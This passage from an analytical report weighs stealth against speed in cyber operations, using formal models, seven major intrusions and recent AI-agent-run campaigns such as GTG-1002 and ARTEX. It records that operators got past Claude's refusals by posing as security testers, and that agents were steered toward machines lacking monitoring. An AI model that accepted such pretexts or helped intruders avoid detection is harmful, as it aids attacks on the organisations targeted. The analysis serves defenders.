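- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still be usable in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
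- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still be usable in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.

The model's Stealth (S) refers to whether a tool stays usable after an attack, whereas stealth in the ordinary sense refers to whether the attack goes unnoticed. An attack can therefore be stealthy even when S is low. For example, an intruder might steal a database without anyone noticing in time, then lose the tool a week later when the victim finds and fixes the weakness.

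The attacker knows today's stakes but only the probabilities of future ones. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes, s, reach it. G(T) is the average gain on those occasions, and w is a discount that makes next year's gains worth less than today's. The value of the resource, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV.

The first term covers periods in which the attacker uses the resource, gains G(T) and may still have the resource afterwards. The second covers periods in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

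V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

In one of their cases, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If a tool rarely survives use, with S at 0.1, the attacker does best to wait for stakes of 3 or more. Stakes are that high in two thirds of years and average 4.5 in those years, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.70, which makes the tool worth about 4.29.

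If S is 0.8, using the tool doesn't shorten its life, so the attacker should use it every year. Its value is then 3.5 / 0.28, or 12.5. That is nearly three times the value of the tool that rarely survives use, though that tool still has value.

The result also depends on how the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev point out that criminals who profit from stolen credit card data face roughly constant stakes, so they should use a tool immediately and for as long as it works. In international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy under the formula is to save the low-S tool for stakes of 16 or more, which occur in one year out of three. A state may therefore hold tools it has never used. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake.

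Both probabilities are hard to estimate for a real tool. Axelrod and Iliev show that P can be close to 1 by citing evidence that, over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox. That evidence predates AI systems that can search for vulnerabilities. A tool can also remain useful for a while after its vulnerability is discovered, since they cite a study in which about 30% of disclosed vulnerabilities were still unpatched after a month.

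### Contests for lasting control

The defender in that model never makes a decision. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game of "stealthy takeover" in which both sides act. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a server, and either can take control at any moment by making a move. For the defender, a move might mean resetting the password or rebuilding the server. Neither sees the other's moves, and players learn who was in control only when they move themselves. Each move carries a fixed penalty. A player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

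Suppose both sides move at regular intervals but start at random times. If the defender moves every 10 days and the attacker every 20, an attack falls in half of the defender's intervals, and each attack gives the attacker control for five days on average. The attacker is therefore in control a quarter of the time.

The costs determine how often each side should move. In one example, a move costs the defender the value of one day of control and the attacker the value of one and a half days. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its pace, the defender moves every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker is in control a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth. If the attacker's cost falls to half a day, the attacker moves every 2 days, the defender moves every 4, and the attacker is in control three quarters of the time.

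Cheaper attacks also take away one of the defender's best options. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can make attacking unprofitable by moving often enough. If an attack costs as much as one and a half days of control is worth, the defender has to move more than once every 3 days. If it costs half a day, the defender has to move more than once a day, and moving that often costs more than permanent control is worth.

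FlipIt can't isolate the value of stealth, because every takeover in the game is hidden. A small change to the rules gives some idea of it. Suppose the defender notices and reverses every takeover after one day. Each attack then gives the attacker one day of control, which is a net loss if the score deducts one and a half days for the resources an attack uses, and a net gain if it deducts half a day. If attacks use few enough resources, an attacker who can't hide can still come out ahead, as long as they can keep getting back in.

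Farhang and Grossklags add detection and reaction times to a game of this kind. If the defender checks the system often enough between attacks, the attacker's average time in control is half the interval between checks, plus the detection and reaction times. With a check every 10 days, 2 days to detect the attacker and 3 to react, each attack yields an average of 10 days of control. The time an attacker needs to break in doesn't affect this result, because Farhang and Grossklags assume that the defender can't detect an attack in progress. Their model therefore leaves out the main danger to a noisy attacker, which is being caught while breaking in.

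Van Dijk and colleagues say that their game suits attackers who want persistent control rather than those on a one-time mission. It fits a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's mail much better than a thief who copies one file. The game also simplifies by treating a whole network as one resource, which the later game *FlipThem* addresses by including several.

### Speed, intensity and control

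Maschmeyer's theory describes, without equations, a trade-off between speed, intensity and control that the models above mostly leave out. He defines speed by the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects. Intensity is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach. Control is how much the attacker controls the target systems and the effects. Other things being equal, he argues, improving one tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes, and one who reaches more systems runs a greater risk of discovery. More control usually requires more preparation and a narrower attack.

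The trade-off arises because these operations depend on secrecy. Maschmeyer holds that discovery typically means failure, and he explains in a summary for Lawfare that the victim can then revoke the intruder's access, fix the vulnerabilities and remove the malware. His argument is persuasive for an operation that has not yet had its effect, but it applies less well to a ransomware crew that has already encrypted the victim's files, since the crew wants the victim to know.

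His measure of speed also includes months of preparation, which dwell time and time to objective leave out. The five operations against Ukraine that he compares took between 3 and 31 months. An intruder who steals data 72 minutes after entry may therefore have run a slow operation by his measure.

Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of "limited utility" ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

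AI could make cyber operations much more useful without disproving the trade-off between speed and control, which holds only when other things are equal. If an agent could do six months of reconnaissance in a week, an attacker could move much faster with no loss of control. The attacker would still have to choose between the two, but from a better set of options. Some of today's slowness may also be organisational rather than technical. An article in War on the Rocks blames the slow pace of US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, on an organisation designed for patient intelligence work.

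### When stealth is worth most

Four conditions largely determine how much an attacker gains from stealth.

| Condition | Stealth is worth little when | Stealth is worth a lot when |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | The attacker can finish well before a defender would stop a noisy intruder | The attack takes as long as that, or longer |
| Choice of target | Almost any victim will do | Only one victim will do |
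| Cost of losing tools | The tools are easy to replace or would soon stop working anyway | The tools are scarce and would otherwise work for years |
| Victim's ignorance | The gain survives discovery | The gain ends with discovery |

A spy who reads a ministry's mail gains something every day until the ministry notices. If the chance of being stopped is constant, the average stay is about 1.44 times the median, or 20 days for a 14-day median and 176 days for a 122-day median. Doubling the median stay therefore doubles how much the spy can read on average, but it barely helps a thief who needs only an hour in a network where the median is already two weeks. Discovery after a theft can still make a stolen password useless, because its owner can change it, but a copied product design keeps most of its value.

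The conditions can conflict. A thief who wants one file from a well-defended laboratory may need only an hour but can't switch to another victim. If the laboratory usually stops noisy intruders within 30 minutes, the thief will probably fail without stealth. An attacker who needs months of access to a water utility might succeed without stealth if nobody watches the network. In both cases, the need for stealth depends on how long that particular defender would take to stop a noisy intruder.

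### Whether cheap tools lower the cost of detection

AI might change the third condition by making tools easier to produce. Axelrod and Iliev analyse a similar change, the growth of a market in zero-day exploits, which use previously unknown software flaws. They conclude that P falls when people put more effort into finding such flaws, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to a potential target. A lower P makes each tool less valuable and gives its owner a reason to use it sooner. AI systems that find flaws quickly could have the same effect.

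A lower P also makes it less important for a tool to survive use. In the die example with P at 0.8, raising S from 0 to 0.8 increases the tool's value from 3.95 to 12.5. If P is only 0.2, S can rise no higher than 0.2, which increases the value from 3.5 to about 4.3. An attacker has little reason to protect a tool that will probably stop working within the year anyway. The same applies if the attacker can replace the tool cheaply, since losing it then means only the price of a replacement and a delay.

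The benefit of easily replacing a tool depends on whether the new one differs in ways that defenders notice. If the same AI model writes the replacement and then directs the attack, it may scan machines and guess passwords in the same pattern as before. A defender who has learned to recognise that pattern could still detect the campaign despite the new code. Easily replaced tools therefore help attackers more against defenders who recognise particular files or servers than against those who recognise behaviour.

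Detection has other consequences for an attacker too. The victim may remove access that took months to obtain and watch more closely for the next attempt, as in Mandiant's case of the ransomware crew that lasted less than two hours. Investigators may also identify the people responsible. A criminal who can move on to another company may care little about losing access to one victim, so cheap tools could remove most of the harm from detection. A spy inside a particular ministry would benefit much less, because new tools don't restore access once the ministry is looking for an intruder.

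## Past operations that needed stealth and those that did not

In the models, stealth matters most to an attacker who needs long access to one particular victim. Under the stealth view, the most serious operations are of this kind. Of seven operations by human attackers, three depended on staying hidden for months or years: Volt Typhoon's access to US infrastructure, the SolarWinds compromise and the BRICKSTORM intrusions. Three others did great harm quickly or in plain view: NotPetya, the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare and the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover. In the seventh, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers hid for months before causing an obvious blackout.

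How long attackers need stealth depends on their goal. Someone who wants to cut off electricity or encrypt a company's servers needs it only until the power is out or the servers are encrypted. A spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's mail needs it the whole time, because the ministry will cut off the access as soon as it finds out.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners described its activity in a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept footholds in some of them for at least five years.

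Once the intruders had working logins, they mostly studied the network, renewed their access and collected diagrams of industrial equipment. This was unlike ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. No such disruption is publicly known, so any judgement of the harm has to be based on what the access would allow.

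At one water utility, intruders spent nine months moving to four servers. The last server sat next to the control equipment and held saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Criminals typically reach a second machine in about half an hour, so the intruders probably chose to move slowly.

Some of Volt Typhoon's five-year stays may include repeated entries, because CISA also describes the group returning to the same organisations over several years to check and refresh its access. Assuming a constant chance of discovery and Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, only about one intruder in 32,000 would last five years. If the stays were continuous, either Volt Typhoon was much quieter than most spies or some of its victims did little to look for intruders.

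The public utility in Littleton, a small Massachusetts town, fits the second explanation at least in part. Intruders were in its network for more than 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. CyberInsider dates their entry to February 2023 and reports that the utility learned of them that November, when the FBI called. The utility had installed a monitoring product in August but hadn't yet fully connected it to the vendor's threat-hunting service.

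The vendor Dragos says in its case study that the utility had few resources and could see little of its industrial network. With help from Dragos, the utility removed the intruders, who had taken no sensitive customer data. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading: Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, the intruders had reached systems close to the control equipment, but the separation between the office and industrial networks kept them out of the industrial one.

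A noisier intruder might also have lasted 300 days in Littleton. But Volt Typhoon had a reason to be quiet even where nobody was watching, because an alarm at one better-defended victim could have led investigators to the others.

Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was exposed. US agencies first described the group publicly in May 2023, and over the following winter the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group used as a relay. By October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, had notified hundreds of victims of a replacement network, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). The new network consisted of short-lived relays that the group could rebuild in under two minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, stressed how much of this effort went purely into making operations hard to discover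 and trace.

That is good evidence that the group considers stealth worth the effort. It also shows that an attacker with enough resources can lose tools and access at some victims and still continue the campaign. The models in which one failure can end the whole campaign underestimate such an attacker's chances.

Volt Typhoon also chose its victims narrowly. Each session through the new relays typically targeted one to five organisations, and often only one, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Hawaii, California and Texas, which host major military sites, were the most frequent targets. A group that wants access to the telecommunications around a particular naval base can't substitute an unrelated company elsewhere.

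### SolarWinds and BRICKSTORM

SolarWinds sells network management software. According to the company's reconstruction, intruders were in its systems by September 2019, and from March 2020 it unknowingly sent customers updates that contained a backdoor. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye exposed it in December 2020, when it traced a theft of its own hacking tools to a SolarWinds update. By then, the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months, and customers had been receiving the backdoor for about nine.

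Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed a tainted update. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had then exploited, less than 1% of those customers. An attacker who could profit from almost any victim would have used far more of that access. These intruders presumably held back because they wanted only certain victims and each additional break-in risked discovery.

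Detecting the intrusion at SolarWinds before March 2020 would have prevented all of the customers' losses. After that, detection at any one customer could have exposed the whole operation, as eventually happened. This is the clearest example here of Maschmeyer's point that reaching more systems raises the risk of discovery. But a customer that found the backdoor in December was too late to protect messages that a spy had read in July. The harm was mostly lost secrets, and there is no official estimate of what they were worth.

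The BRICKSTORM intrusions, which Mandiant linked to suspected Chinese spies, show that a long stay in a network can consist of many short thefts. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, technology companies and outsourcing providers. The intruders searched the mailboxes of developers, administrators and people whose work touched on Chinese economic interests. They also downloaded source code, which could help them find new flaws in the companies' products. Some victims also offered a route to their customers.

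Some of these thefts were quick. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder copied an entire server in under five minutes. Reaching a position from which to copy it may have taken much longer, but an intruder who wanted only that server didn't need 393 days, the average time the BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected. The long stay was valuable because new mail kept arriving and the intruders could return for whatever they wanted next.

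Early detection would have prevented only some of the harm. In several cases the intruders had removed the backdoor by the time investigators looked, and only old backups still contained it.

Discovery did not always end the intrusion. In one case, the intruder installed a new copy of the backdoor after the victim had begun to investigate. Kutscher says BRICKSTORM access routinely survives standard clean-up. A spy with several ways back in can keep access for a while after being discovered, but the victim then knows to move its secrets elsewhere.

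### NotPetya, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover

NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, spread within hours from Ukraine to companies around the world on 27 June 2017. The US and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The shipping company Maersk put its loss at $250–300 million in its annual report, and the US Justice Department later put the losses of three American victims at nearly $1 billion. The often-quoted total of $10 billion is a White House estimate that a former official gave to *Wired*, and no published accounts support it.

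By the time most victims' staff noticed NotPetya, it was already wrecking machines, so stopping it earlier would have required automatic blocking. But it reached its first victims through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and the security company ESET found tainted updates going back to April. The attackers needed about ten weeks of hidden access at the small company that made M.E.Doc before they could openly damage other organizations' machines. If the company had discovered them in May, it could probably have prevented the attack in that form.

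The Change Healthcare attack needed less preparation, as far as outsiders can tell. Change, a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth, processes payments and claims for much of American healthcare. Witty (2024), then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a House committee that on 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that didn't require a second form of identification. They moved through the network and stole data, then launched ransomware nine days after logging in.

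The intruders' nine-day stay matched Mandiant's median for ransomware in 2025. The harm was extraordinary because so many hospitals, pharmacies and insurers depended on this one victim. Witty estimated that the stolen data might cover a third of Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*, and the company later raised the number to about 190 million people. UnitedHealth reported that its own costs for 2024 totaled about $3.1 billion, which excludes the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid.

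Detection in the first few days could have prevented the encryption and perhaps much of the theft. When the ransomware appeared, UnitedHealth did not yet know how the criminals had entered, so it immediately cut off Change's data centres, ThePrint reports from the testimony. The ransomware and the disconnection both contributed to the weeks of disruption that followed, but the public record doesn't show how much each caused.

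Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, faced a similar choice in 2025 and shut down its own systems to limit the attack, according to The Record's *Cyberattack forces Jaguar Land Rover to tell staff to stay at home*. Production stopped on 1 September. Three weeks later, JLR extended the pause to 1 October, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). The factories then restarted in phases.

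The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, used a model to estimate that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event to ever hit the UK'* reports a £1.5 billion government loan guarantee to support the supply chain.

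In its own results for July to September 2025, JLR reported £196 million in exceptional costs from the incident. This figure is firmer but covers less, because it leaves out suppliers' losses and most of the profit JLR lost on cars it didn't build.

There is no public information on how long the intruders were inside JLR before the shutdown, so the case can't show whether they were quick, quiet or simply unnoticed. It does show that criminals can stop a national industry without hiding afterwards, since a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters openly claimed the attack.

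Both companies detected the attacks too late to avoid a drastic response. A defender who doesn't know how far an intruder has got may have to disconnect everything, which can itself stop the business. An attacker who wants disruption could therefore succeed even after detection, if it has got far enough to frighten the victim into shutting down, but an attacker who wants secrets gains nothing from a shutdown.

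### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They had entered the companies' office networks through malicious emails and spent at least six months inside, collecting passwords and learning how staff operated the grid. The US government later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

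The companies discovered the attack when it took effect. Operators saw breakers opening on their screens and couldn't stop it from happening. The attackers had damaged equipment needed for remote control, but staff restored the power within about six hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Detecting the attackers in the summer or autumn of 2015 would very probably have prevented this blackout. Detection an hour after it began changed little except how quickly power was restored. The attackers had to stay hidden for months before the blackout because they needed that time to learn how to operate unfamiliar equipment.

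The attackers in Ukraine hid for six months and caused a power cut of a few hours, which did much less economic damage than the attack on JLR. The length of an attacker's stay is a poor guide to the harm, which depends more on what the victim does and how quickly it can recover. Ukrainian engineers could restore power by closing breakers by hand, while JLR had no manual way to run its factories.

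### What the seven operations have in common

| Operation | Time inside | How the victim learned | Harm | Would early detection have prevented it? | Stealth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Five years or more in some networks, over 300 days at Littleton | The FBI called, at Littleton | Access that could allow disruption, no known disruption | Yes at that victim, though the campaign continued | Until the effect, for as long as the attacker waits |
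| SolarWinds | About 15 months at the supplier, up to nine at customers | FireEye investigated a theft from itself | Secrets from nine agencies and about 100 companies, no official price | Yes before March 2020, partly afterwards | Throughout |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days on average | Varied, sometimes a search of old backups | Mail and source code, no official price | Partly | Throughout |
| NotPetya | About ten weeks at the supplier, hours or less at most victims | Machines stopped working | Nearly $1 billion at three US victims, $250–300 million at Maersk | Yes at the supplier, hardly at the others | Until the effect |
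| Change Healthcare | Nine days | Ransomware locked its systems | About $3.1 billion to UnitedHealth in 2024 | Mostly | Until the effect |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Not public | Not public in detail | £1.9 billion to the UK economy (modelled), £196 million in direct costs | Unknown | Until the effect |
| Ukraine's grid | At least six months | The power went off | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Very probably | Until the effect |

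The table is evidence against the stealth view's broadest claim, that the most serious operations need months of access. The NotPetya, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover attacks all caused harm on a national scale, and nine days of access were enough for the Change attack. A government that watched only for the ability to hide for months would have missed it.

The table is still consistent with the narrower claim that some operations need stealth. Espionage needs it throughout when its value depends on continuing to read the target's information. Access that a state holds in reserve needs it until the state uses that access, on a date not known in advance. Nothing in the table suggests that an easily detected intruder could have done either against an attentive defender.

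Breaking in before a war gives attackers time to learn how the grid works. The attackers in Ukraine needed that time, and Volt Typhoon was collecting the same sort of knowledge. An attacker who waits until the war starts must also get in while every utility is on alert. Still, much of Volt Typhoon's slowness may have been caution, so a fast enough attacker might not need access held in reserve. That argument becomes much stronger if AI shortens the learning from months to hours, at least for utilities like Littleton's that have few people watching.

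The three fast or open cases support the speed view's claim about harm more than its claim about noise. There is no evidence in any of them that a noisy attacker beat a defender who had noticed in time. Change's intruders went undetected for nine days, and NotPetya's attackers went undetected at M.E.Doc for about ten weeks. If stealth means going undetected, whether through skill or because nobody was looking, the attackers in all three cases had some. The cases support the weaker claim that a short period without detection can be enough for enormous harm.

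Change and JLR also show that a single breach can cause a national emergency if thousands of other organisations depend on the victim. The speed view needs such cases because an operator who attacks thousands of organisations at random would mostly hit small ones, and hundreds of small ransomware cases may never add up to a national emergency. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 organisations in the earlier example are hubs of this sort, and each has the same 5% chance of being breached. The operator then has a 64% chance of breaching at least one, assuming that the attempts are independent and that hubs are no better defended than other organisations. Change's portal makes the second assumption more plausible.

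### Cases that nobody can count

The table lists seven famous operations, so it leaves out the best-hidden ones, as Mandiant's records do. NotPetya and the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown were impossible to hide, but SolarWinds and BRICKSTORM are known only because somebody eventually found them.

An operation can stay out of public view for years. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes a group called QTFY, which US officials revealed in August 2026. It had been active since 2018 and had entered networks at NASA, the Federal Reserve and several government departments. The FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019, about seven years before the public learned of it. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told the outlet that some of the Chinese companies building such networks had operated for a few years before anyone found them.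 His colleague Horka warned that the hundreds of known Volt Typhoon victims are not a complete count, Kapko reports.

QTFY also shows that an espionage group need not be quiet at every stage. Its scanning tool processed over two million tasks in a single day in 2024, many of which must have appeared in logs. Internet-facing systems are scanned so often that one more probe attracts little attention. Stealth matters much more once an intruder is inside a network, where the same scanning would stand out.

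Victims seldom publicise failed attacks, so these are mostly missing too. The officials who exposed QTFY mentioned unsuccessful attempts on the Senate and on an election system, and Bloomberg Government reports that UnitedHealth faced more than 450,000 intrusion attempts a year, though it wasn't clear what counted as an attempt. The seven cases show which kinds of harm are possible with little stealth or with a great deal of it, but not how often either approach works.

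Losses from open attacks are also easier to add up. A carmaker can count the cars it didn't build, but nobody knows what a foreign government gained from reading another government's mail for nine months. This is partly why the large sums in the table all come from open attacks, so the table doesn't prove that hidden operations do less harm.

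## Attacks that criminals and states ran with AI

People carried out all seven of those operations. Since September 2025, investigators have also found intrusions in which an AI agent chose and ran most of the steps. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models and so have a commercial interest in how dangerous the attacks look.

### GTG-1002

The first reported case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed "a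 handful" of successful intrusions.

The human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and entering the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so its data don't show how many alerts the agent set off at the victims.

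Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors can make an agent less effective and also easier to detect, because each attempt to use a bad credential creates a failed login that the victim could notice.

The evidence suggests that once the group had the information it wanted, it handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Reading a ministry's mail for a year requires stealth, but the agent that breaks in doesn't have to be the one that stays. If a noisy agent enters while nobody is watching and quieter people take over, it risks being caught in the act only for the first few hours. Its activity still leaves records, though, and a defender who reads them later may find the way in and close it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the other teams kept their access.

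### What the AI provider could see

As far as the public record shows, the AI provider, Anthropic, detected GTG-1002. It says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It doesn't say whether any victim had already noticed, so we can't tell from this case whether ordinary defenders detect a noisy agent.

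The case does show that an attacker who rents a model faces a second defender, the model's provider. The provider can see the attacks on all 30 targets, while each target sees only the attack on its own network. By banning the accounts, the provider can interrupt the whole campaign, much as a single exposure does in the models of shared tools. Here, though, some intrusions succeeded before the provider acted. The operators had claimed to be employees of security firms doing legitimate tests, which got them past Claude's refusals for long enough to launch the campaign.

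An attacker who runs a model on their own computers would not face that check. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found Chinese-speaking attackers running a model on their own server to direct intrusions at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

Renting a model from a less watchful provider may work nearly as well. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert in November 2026 about ARTEX, a free tool for directing AI agents. The alert cites an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, which mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing.

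Some attackers use other people's accounts instead. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen access keys for AI models to search for more keys. Banning an account works less well when it belongs to a victim. Detection by AI providers is therefore useful mainly against attackers who need the best commercial models, and fewer attackers will need them as freely available models improve.

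### The Sysdig case

The second well-documented case has no known victim. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a browser, and found cloud credentials on the machine. The attacker used those credentials to get a key for a second server and, in a last stage that took 113 seconds, copied an internal database from it.

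Clark's timeline of the attack runs for nearly 69 minutes, although he says the whole attack took less than an hour. He records no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials. The attacker was active for only about 21 minutes, so one who skipped the pause could have finished much sooner.

Clark doesn't say whether the target was a live organisation or a decoy that Sysdig had set up to attract attackers. He mentions no victim, notification or attempt at containment. Sysdig recorded the commands at each stage, which it could have done with either a decoy or a customer running its software. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026) describes another agent attacking a marimo notebook on 29 May. Two such recordings within three weeks make a decoy somewhat more likely, though far from certain.

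If the target was a decoy, the speed is still real, but nobody was going to interrupt the attack, and the credentials may have been easier to find than they would be elsewhere. The case would then resemble a test on an undefended cyber range. Even if the target was a real company, the account doesn't show that the agent acted faster than a defender who was trying to stop it.

### What CrowdStrike counted

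In September 2026, Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's intelligence work, said in an interview that the company had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than it had in the year before (Nicole 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). This is a count of attackers, each of which might have broken into dozens of organisations or none.

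Meyers did not say what makes an attacker "agentic", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person who has an agent scan a network and then does everything else by hand. He was speaking at CrowdStrike's own conference, where the outlet's video service was a paid media partner, although Nicole notes that CrowdStrike had no editorial control.

CrowdStrike later reported roughly 45 attacks in September and 126 in October before the month was over. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) takes these numbers from CyberScoop. Attacks probably did increase, since several other organisations also saw a rise. But the researchers were also learning what ARTEX looks like, so they may have recognised attacks in October that they would have missed in September.

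Meyers' figures on speed are more useful. An AI agent working for Vault Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. He says a person usually runs up to 40 an hour, so a person would need more than 27 hours to run that many. As in the earlier model of a team with too many alerts, this speed helps the attacker only if the agent can finish before the defender acts on an alert.

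### The campaigns of autumn 2026

Many of the later cases involve ARTEX. Its developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, or attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The operator sets a goal and connects a model of their choice, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. The developer withdrew the code in October because of the abuse, but copies still circulate. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX by November. One was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for long-running espionage against telephone companies.

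The most detailed accounts are of two Chinese campaigns. In one, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used stolen credentials from ConnectWise, whose backup service has standing access to customers' Microsoft 365 systems. CrowdStrike attributes the other to a group it calls Vapor Panda. The ConnectWise figures come mainly from Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), and the Vapor Panda figures from The Vanguard USA.

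| | Storm-0940 and ConnectWise | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 2,250 customer systems | More than 200 organisations in 11 days |
| Known successes | Sign-ins to more than 300 customer systems | Nine organisations confirmed, about 140 judged compromised |
| Speed | Privileged access within three hours in several attacks | More than 1,500 commands an hour at times |
| First public alarm | The security firm Huntress, a day after it saw the sign-ins | CrowdStrike, 12 days after the campaign began |

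Defenders noticed the ConnectWise attack quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (2026) reports that ConnectWise saw suspicious activity on 15 October and found on the 17th that its credentials had been misused. It then took several services offline. Huntress told customers to look for changes made since 13 October, which suggests that the intruders had been active for days rather than weeks. That is shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median, but the intruders still had time to sign in to hundreds of systems.

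The quick detection may have hurt the attackers more later on. In one customer's system, they had added credentials that would have stayed valid until 2028, and Huntress found and removed one of them. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Nobody has published how much of that access survived the clean-up, which matters more to a spy than the number of sign-ins.

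Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies, which are the sort of victims the stealth view is about. At one Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used keys from it to read mailboxes. So a fast agent can get at a government's secrets. CrowdStrike exposed the campaign after less than two weeks, so it is unknown whether the agent could have kept reading the mailboxes for months.

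The operator also cared about detection. The Vanguard USA reports that in one case, the operator told the agents to find machines that weren't running CrowdStrike's monitoring software. This suggests the operator wasn't confident that speed alone would be enough.

The attackers that Kaspersky studied mixed both approaches. They broke in by hand, looked around for a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the accounts that administer the whole network, and the most active stage lasted less than an hour. Help Net Security doesn't report whether any victim noticed during the two weeks of inactivity. Attackers who use an agent can still move slowly for part of an attack.

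### What has changed since Mandiant's judgement

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. GTG-1002 doesn't contradict this, because its handful of intrusions was a tiny share of that year's break-ins. Mandiant sells services for defending against intruders, so it had little commercial reason to play down AI's role.

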